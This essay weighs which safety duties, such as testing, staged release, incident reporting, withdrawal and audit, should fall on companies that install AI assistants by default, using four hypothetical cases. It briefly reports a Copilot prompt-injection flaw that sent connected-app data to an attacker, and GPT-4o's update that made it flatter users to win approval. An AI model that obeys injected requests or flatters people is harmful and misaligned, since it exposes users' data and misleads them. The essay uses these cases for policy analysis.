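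This is a reconstruction that joins points scholars of accident law, competition and AI policy have made separately. Four hypothetical cases help to test it:

- *The unused app.* A phone maker puts an assistant on 50 million phones, connects it to the owner's email and gives it a button that almost nobody presses.
- *The popular download.* An assistant that only answers questions comes with no device, and 100 million people have installed it themselves.
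- *The hospital tablet.* A company supplies children's hospitals with 5,000 tablets, each with one assistant that answers patients' questions.
- *The sealed model.* A phone maker sells 20 million phones with an assistant that can work in other apps. The model runs on its developer's servers, where the phone maker can't inspect it.

### Reach is not the same as risk

Defaults bring models to people who did not choose them, as when Google replaced Google Assistant with Gemini on phones people already owned. But an assistant preinstalled for 50 million people will give bad advice to very few of them if almost nobody uses it.

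Wide use can also distort safety statistics. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a raw count of incidents can't show whether an AI system is more harmful or just more widely used, and recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. Suppose one assistant causes 200 injuries in 100 million conversations and another causes 20 in 1 million. The smaller assistant is ten times as dangerous per conversation, so a regulator deciding which one to remove from phones should start with that one. But if the regulator had time to get only one of them repaired, choosing the larger would prevent more injuries.

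The objection that being installed on many phones doesn't in itself make an assistant risky is therefore a good reason to measure its size by conversations instead of phones. Size still matters, because the number of people harmed depends on both the failure rate and the amount of use.

An assistant with access to private data can be dangerous even if its owner never uses it, because the harm a flaw can do depends more on what the assistant can open than on how often it is used. In August 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot that researchers at the security company Varonis had found. A specially made web address could start a request without the user's consent and send data from connected apps to an attacker, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

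### Whether choosing an assistant protects people

People who picked their assistant have at least thought about it and probably know of an alternative, but this may help them little if the model later changes. Most of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in April 2025 had presumably sought it out, but they did so before an update that month made it flatter them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that with so many users "a single default can't capture every preference". "Default" here means the model's standard behaviour, which OpenAI sets even for people who chose the app with care.

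Choosing an assistant also does little to protect people from wrong answers that look right. Someone who compared five assistants before picking one may know no more about medicine doses than someone who uses the one preinstalled on their device.

People who chose their assistant and people who use the default probably differ more once a fault becomes known. Those who chose are more likely to know how to leave, while roughly a third of people in the Bing experiment appeared never to reconsider their search engine. The experiment did not measure whether they could recognise dangerous answers, so the claim that default users are poorer judges of a model is still an inference.

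Children in hospital are less able to judge an answer about their treatment, and they can't switch to another assistant. But this vulnerability comes from their age and illness, and it would be just as great if the hospital had compared 20 assistants before choosing one.

The premise is more convincing as a claim that people who can't judge a model or leave it need protection, and that many default users are in this position. But this claim also supports duties towards many people who download a popular assistant themselves.

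### What a distributor can do about another company's model

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey applies Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider to online platforms. In *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022), she points out that judges have relied on the goal of preventing harm at each stage in the growth of product liability, from cars to mass-produced goods and online shopping.

The California court that allowed a claim against Amazon over an exploding battery reasoned similarly that Amazon can press companies up the supply chain to make products safer, and can pass some of the cost of liability to its sellers. The technology think tank ITIF (2021) opposed a bill that would have gone further and covered marketplaces that never handle the goods. ITIF argued that a marketplace connects buyers with sellers and is not a seller itself.

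That defence suits a website with millions of listings better than a phone maker. Samsung sells the phone, decides what the power button opens, and has to check only a few assistants.

Checking a model is harder when it is closed to inspection. Samsung's Galaxy S26 has a Gemini feature that can order an Uber to the airport on a spoken request. Samsung's support page *Gemini multi-app function not working properly on Galaxy S26* states that Google provides the feature as a beta, an unfinished version that may have problems, and delivers it through server updates. Samsung sells the phone but can't repair the feature, and its advice to owners includes waiting for those updates.

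An article in Fast Company Middle East argues that companies building on a model can't easily find the weaknesses they inherit from it. This is true of rare faults and of faults that only the training records would reveal. But a phone maker can ask a model it can't inspect 300 questions about a medicine and read the answers. It can also refuse the model access to email, assign the phone's assistant button to another assistant, or require advance notice of updates in the contract.

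A law that put every duty on the distributor could nevertheless make assistants less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of a developer and a second company that adapts its AI for customers. The developer invests in safety first, the second company adds to it, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. In a simple version with illustrative numbers, their profits are

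developer's profit = 2s − d²

second company's profit = 2s − (s − d)²

where d is the safety the developer adds and s is the safety of the finished product. With no regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company earns 3.

| Rule | Added by developer | Added by second company | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
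| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second company must deliver at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must add at least 1.1, and the product must reach 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In the second row, the developer stops investing because the law forces the other company to make up the difference. Safety then falls below the level the companies would have reached without any rule. When both companies have to meet a standard, safety rises and both earn more, because each can count on the other's contribution.

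The result assumes that the distributor can make the model safer, but a phone maker that installs Gemini unchanged can do little beyond limiting what the assistant may do. It also assumes that the developer is willing to invest in safety without a legal duty, which it may not be if customers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Still, Laufer and colleagues give a good reason not to regulate distributors alone, especially with a weak standard.

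### Reputation and lawsuits

Large companies have reasons to avoid harming their customers even without a legal duty. In February 2026 Apple was preparing to postpone several new Siri functions after problems in testing, according to Bloomberg's *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026). Apple may have found only that the functions did not work well enough to sell phones, but its customers would still have benefited from the delay.

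Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that lawsuits add little to the safety of widely sold products, because attention from customers and regulators already gives companies strong reasons to make them safe. Product liability had produced no measurable gain in safety for any of the few widely sold products that researchers had studied. On average, each dollar that reaches an injured customer also costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

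The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky thought this evidence far too thin for so large a conclusion. In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), they accuse Polinsky and Shavell of "inexplicable confidence in market incentives" and in a regulatory system with well-known failings. They also think the calculation leaves out the law's main purpose, which is to let people wrongfully injured by a dangerous product hold its manufacturer accountable. Polinsky and Shavell stood by their view in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. The dispute is partly about values, because Polinsky and Shavell deliberately left fairness out of their original analysis.

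The sceptical argument applies poorly to default assistants. Market pressure works when customers notice harm and leave, but a patient who follows an assistant's bad advice may never connect the harm with the phone, and people are slow to leave a default. Polinsky and Shavell also rely on regulation to prevent part of the harm, but AI safety laws require little of distributors. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, who can't punish it by shopping elsewhere, and this applies to the women whose photographs Grok altered.

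The hospital tablet is a problem for the other side, because Polinsky and Shavell expect market forces and regulation to be weaker for products that few people buy. Journalists watch Google closely, but a fault that harms three children on an obscure tablet may never be reported. If so, small distributors may need outside pressure more than large ones do, and distribution power is the wrong measure of who lacks a reason to be careful.

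Better liability law could also reduce the need for new duties. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that US courts extend negligence law to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. It also proposes that courts let a jury hear a case without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. These changes would help a user whose assistant emptied a bank account and give developers more reason to test, but a phone maker could still argue that it had not been careless itself.

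### Whether new duties would protect the largest companies

Safety work has fixed costs, which are easier to bear when spread over many customers. Suppose a distributor runs the 300,000 test conversations needed to catch a one-in-100,000 fault. If reading each one takes two minutes and the reader earns €30 an hour, the test costs €300,000. That adds 1.5 cents to each of the 20 million phones with the sealed model, but €60 to each of the 5,000 hospital tablets.

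A phone maker that has to pay for such a test may also stop considering assistants from small developers, since Google can offer more paperwork and a longer track record. One remedy is to let several distributors rely on the same independent test, as long as they use the same model with the same settings.

Exempting small companies is the usual answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on regulation, gives the example of US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue, which are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. But a size-based exemption would leave out the hospital tablet, whose users are the most vulnerable.

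The effect on competition also depends on who has to pass the test. When Google is allowed to require rival assistants to qualify for access to Android, the burden falls on companies trying to enter the market. If the same test applied to whichever assistant was the default, the burden would fall mainly on Google. Duties on defaults can therefore favour newcomers, provided that newcomers don't have to meet them while they are still little known.

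Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, proposes a lighter approach called "assistant neutrality". Companies with built-in assistants would have a narrow set of duties to preserve transparency and user choice, and regulators would not prescribe how to rank links or design pages. Such duties would cost little and address the lack of choice directly. They would do less about errors such as a wrong drug dose, which clear labelling does not make less dangerous.

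These objections narrow the argument for added duties but do not defeat it. Distribution power is a reason to ask more of a company when people actually use the assistant and the company can do something about its flaws. It does not justify making the distributor responsible for everything the developer does, or ignoring small assistants that serve vulnerable people.

### Six possible duties

| Duty | Who can perform it | Main cost | What it would catch |
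|---|---|---|---|
| Test the exact default model before placement | Distributor, with the developer's help | Staff time, which weighs most on small distributors | Common faults and dangers that testers think to look for |
| Staged release | Developer | Most users wait for improvements | Less common faults, if somebody is watching for them |
| Incident reporting by distributors | Distributor | Sorting complaints | Harm that appears only in ordinary use |
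| Rapid withdrawal | Developer for the model, distributor for the button | Users lose functions they rely on | Nothing new, but it limits harm from known faults |
| Easy removal | Distributor | Very little | Nothing new, but it lets attentive users leave |
| Outside audit | Independent testers | Fees and access to confidential systems | Faults that the companies overlooked or preferred not to find |

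A distributor would have to test the version its customers get, and retest it whenever the developer changes the model. The phone maker with the sealed model could afford to run the large test five times a year, at 7.5 cents per phone. But it can't retest at the right time unless the developer announces each change beforehand, so the distributor's duty to test requires a duty on the developer to give notice.

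The tablet company could start with 300 questions about one medicine its patients often take. At the same rate of pay, this would cost €300, or 6 cents per tablet. The smaller test would miss many faults the larger one might find, but it would focus on the answers most likely to hurt those children.

### How much staged release would help

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users before everyone else gets it. In the dangerous-advice example, with one failure per 100,000 conversations and 500 million conversations a day, a full release would produce 10,000 failures in two days. A two-day trial on 1 per cent of traffic would produce about 100.

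The trial saves the other 9,900 people only if the developer notices the fault and stops. If one in 1,000 people who receive the advice reports it, the chance of getting even one report from 100 failures is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^100 ≈ 9.5%

More than nine times out of ten, the trial would end with no complaint and the developer would release the model to everyone. If the developer kept the trial going until the first report, that would take about 20 days on average, compared with five hours after a full release, and just as many people would have received the dangerous advice before the report came in. The trial would reduce the harm after that, because during a week of repairs the model would give the advice 350 times at 1 per cent of traffic, compared with 35,000 times after a full release.

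A developer can do better by looking for faults itself. Suppose an automatic checker catches half of the 100 failures and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless conversations. The trial includes 10 million conversations, so the checker would flag about 50 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. One person could read them all in a working week. Automatic checks alone are not enough, though. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

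*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers set conditions that automatically reverse a staged release, such as a data leak or an unusual pattern in how an assistant uses other software. A developer that decides in advance when to stop is less likely to explain away a bad result just before a launch.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows why a staged release might not catch a flaw. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks may have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Because the trial measured users' approval, a model that had learned to seek approval could do well in it. A longer or larger trial could have made OpenAI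 more confident in its mistaken decision to release the update.

The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to consider an additional trial with volunteers. A random sample would be better, since people who volunteer to test an experimental version are likely to know more about AI than the average phone owner.

Delay also causes harm when the new model is safer. Suppose the old model fails three times in 100,000 conversations and the new one once. Keeping 99 per cent of traffic on the old model for two days would cause about 19,800 failures that an immediate release would have avoided. This is a strong objection to a fixed waiting period for every update. Developers should be able to release an urgent repair quickly and introduce a new personality or the power to make payments more slowly.

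Only the company that controls the servers can divide users in this way. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests another form of staging, in which a developer first supplies a hosted model to a few selected companies and can still update or withdraw it easily. A phone maker could take part by offering a new assistant on one type of phone before adding it to the others.

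### Reporting without flooding the regulator

Distributors hear about problems that developers miss. An angry customer may call the phone maker because its name is on the box. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident can be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and apps, and that no single party sees them all.

Current rules do little to bring those signs together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that each reporting duty in its survey required one party to report on what it controlled. None required anyone to combine the reports or compare models. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland, had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

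The definition of an incident can also leave gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that an incident involving an advanced model may not count as serious under the Act if nothing physical was damaged. Requiring distributors to pass on credible warnings, as well as proven injuries, could reveal faults before they hurt anyone.

More reports can make a regulator's job harder. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents an economic model of rules that make banks report suspected money laundering. In the model, very high fines for missing a case lead banks to report too much, which makes each report less informative. Suppose a regulator can investigate 100 reports a month. If it receives 100 and half concern real dangers, it will find 50. If companies afraid of fines send 10,000, of which 60 concern real dangers, a random selection of 100 will contain fewer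 than one of those 60 on average.

Italian data suggest that stricter oversight needn't have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts, because inspectors can question useless reports as well as missing ones, while a fine for missing a case only pushes banks to send more.

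For assistants, a sensible rule would require distributors to send the regulator urgent warnings about serious harm and to group all other complaints by fault. If 2,000 customers complained about the same wrong dose, the regulator would receive one report with a count of 2,000. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open question. The report should also give the number of conversations, so the regulator can calculate a rate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that a system for reports about agents must filter out masses of spurious ones, especially if agents can file reports themselves.

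### Withdrawal, removal and audit

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the correction of a released model into preparation, monitoring, response and follow-up. Preparation matters most for speed, because a company needs to know beforehand who can withdraw a model and what will replace it. A company can also use a stopgap. OpenAI quickly reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the model's standing instructions before it began restoring the previous version.

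If the model that gives dangerous advice has been fully released, withdrawing it within a day instead of repairing it over a week would reduce that week's failures from 35,000 to 5,000. But people may depend on the assistant for other things, such as reading the screen aloud. A developer could block only questions about doses, and a distributor could send those questions to a medicines database. Removing the whole assistant makes more sense when an attacker can use it to read private messages.

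Making a default assistant easy to remove takes so little effort that it is justified even if it rarely prevents harm. It would let owners who don't use the assistant cut its connection to their email, which would reduce the danger from a future attack. It would do little for inattentive owners and nothing for a stranger whom the assistant defames.

An outside audit is the most expensive of these duties, but companies have little reason to look for a fault that would delay a profitable launch. Writing for Wolters Kluwer, Ribera Martínez borrows from political science the distinction between "police patrol" oversight, in which officials inspect companies directly, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders study published information and complain when they find a problem. Fire alarms cost the regulator less and suit faults that users and researchers can see, but patrols are better for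 faults hidden in internal tests or private logs.

A yearly audit of a single model would soon be out of date. Auditors could instead check how the company approves changes and test the current model without warning several times a year. Bologa recommends that competition officials who decide on access to phones also use what the EU's AI Office learns from its inquiries. The office has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, so sharing the results where the law allows would take less work than asking the same questions twice.

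### What should trigger the duties

Lawmakers need a simple rule for deciding which assistants to examine. Many AI laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that such thresholds don't account for how people use the model afterwards. Rules based on an assistant's number of users, its default status, or its power to act in other apps would relate more directly to the concerns about defaults.

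Suppose the threshold for users is 10 million a month, and 15 million people regularly use the assistant with the sealed model. The triggers would sort the four cases as follows:

| Case | At least 10 million monthly users | Default status | Power to act in other apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused app | No | Yes | Yes, because it can use email |
| Popular download | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital tablet | No | Yes | No |
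| Sealed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A count of users is the best guide to how many people a common fault could harm. It treats a popular download and a sealed model alike, which makes sense if their answers are equally unreliable. But it doesn't reflect the risk to children or the risk from an unused app that has access to email. The count also needs a minimum amount of use, or someone who pressed a button by accident would count as much as someone who talks to the assistant every day.

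Default status identifies people who may not have chosen their assistant, but a rule based on it would cover too many products. Nearly every app with a built-in chatbot has a default assistant, including a bakery's app that answers questions about cakes. A distributor could also avoid the rule by asking customers to confirm its preferred assistant during set-up. And the rule would not cover the popular download, although a fault in it could harm more people than a fault in any of the other three.

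An assistant's power to act for its user is the best trigger for security duties. Bologa distinguishes this power, and the power to read private information, from a platform's power to shut out rivals, and warns that one company can hold both kinds. A new assistant with 1,000 users can still empty their accounts, so there is a good case for basic security tests before any assistant, whatever its size, gets access to them. But this trigger would not cover an assistant that only gives medical advice.

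Each trigger could lead to different duties. High use could create duties to release the model in stages, report usage figures regularly and arrange an outside audit. Default status could require the distributor to test the model, pass on serious complaints and make removal easy, though the bakery would have less to do than a phone maker. The power to act could add duties to test security and plan for rapid withdrawal. The company with the sealed model would have to arrange all of this, but the developer would carry out the staged release because only the developer can.

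*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using easily measured thresholds as a first filter, followed by closer examination. The same approach would suit user numbers. A regulator would examine any assistant that passed 10 million users, and its findings could determine how much testing the assistant needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure.

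None of the three triggers depends on how vulnerable the users are. The default-status trigger applies to the hospital tablet, but it would apply equally to a tablet for hospital accountants. A separate rule could cover assistants that a company supplies for children or patients. The company would know from its sales contracts that the rule applied, even if it had sold only 5,000 tablets.
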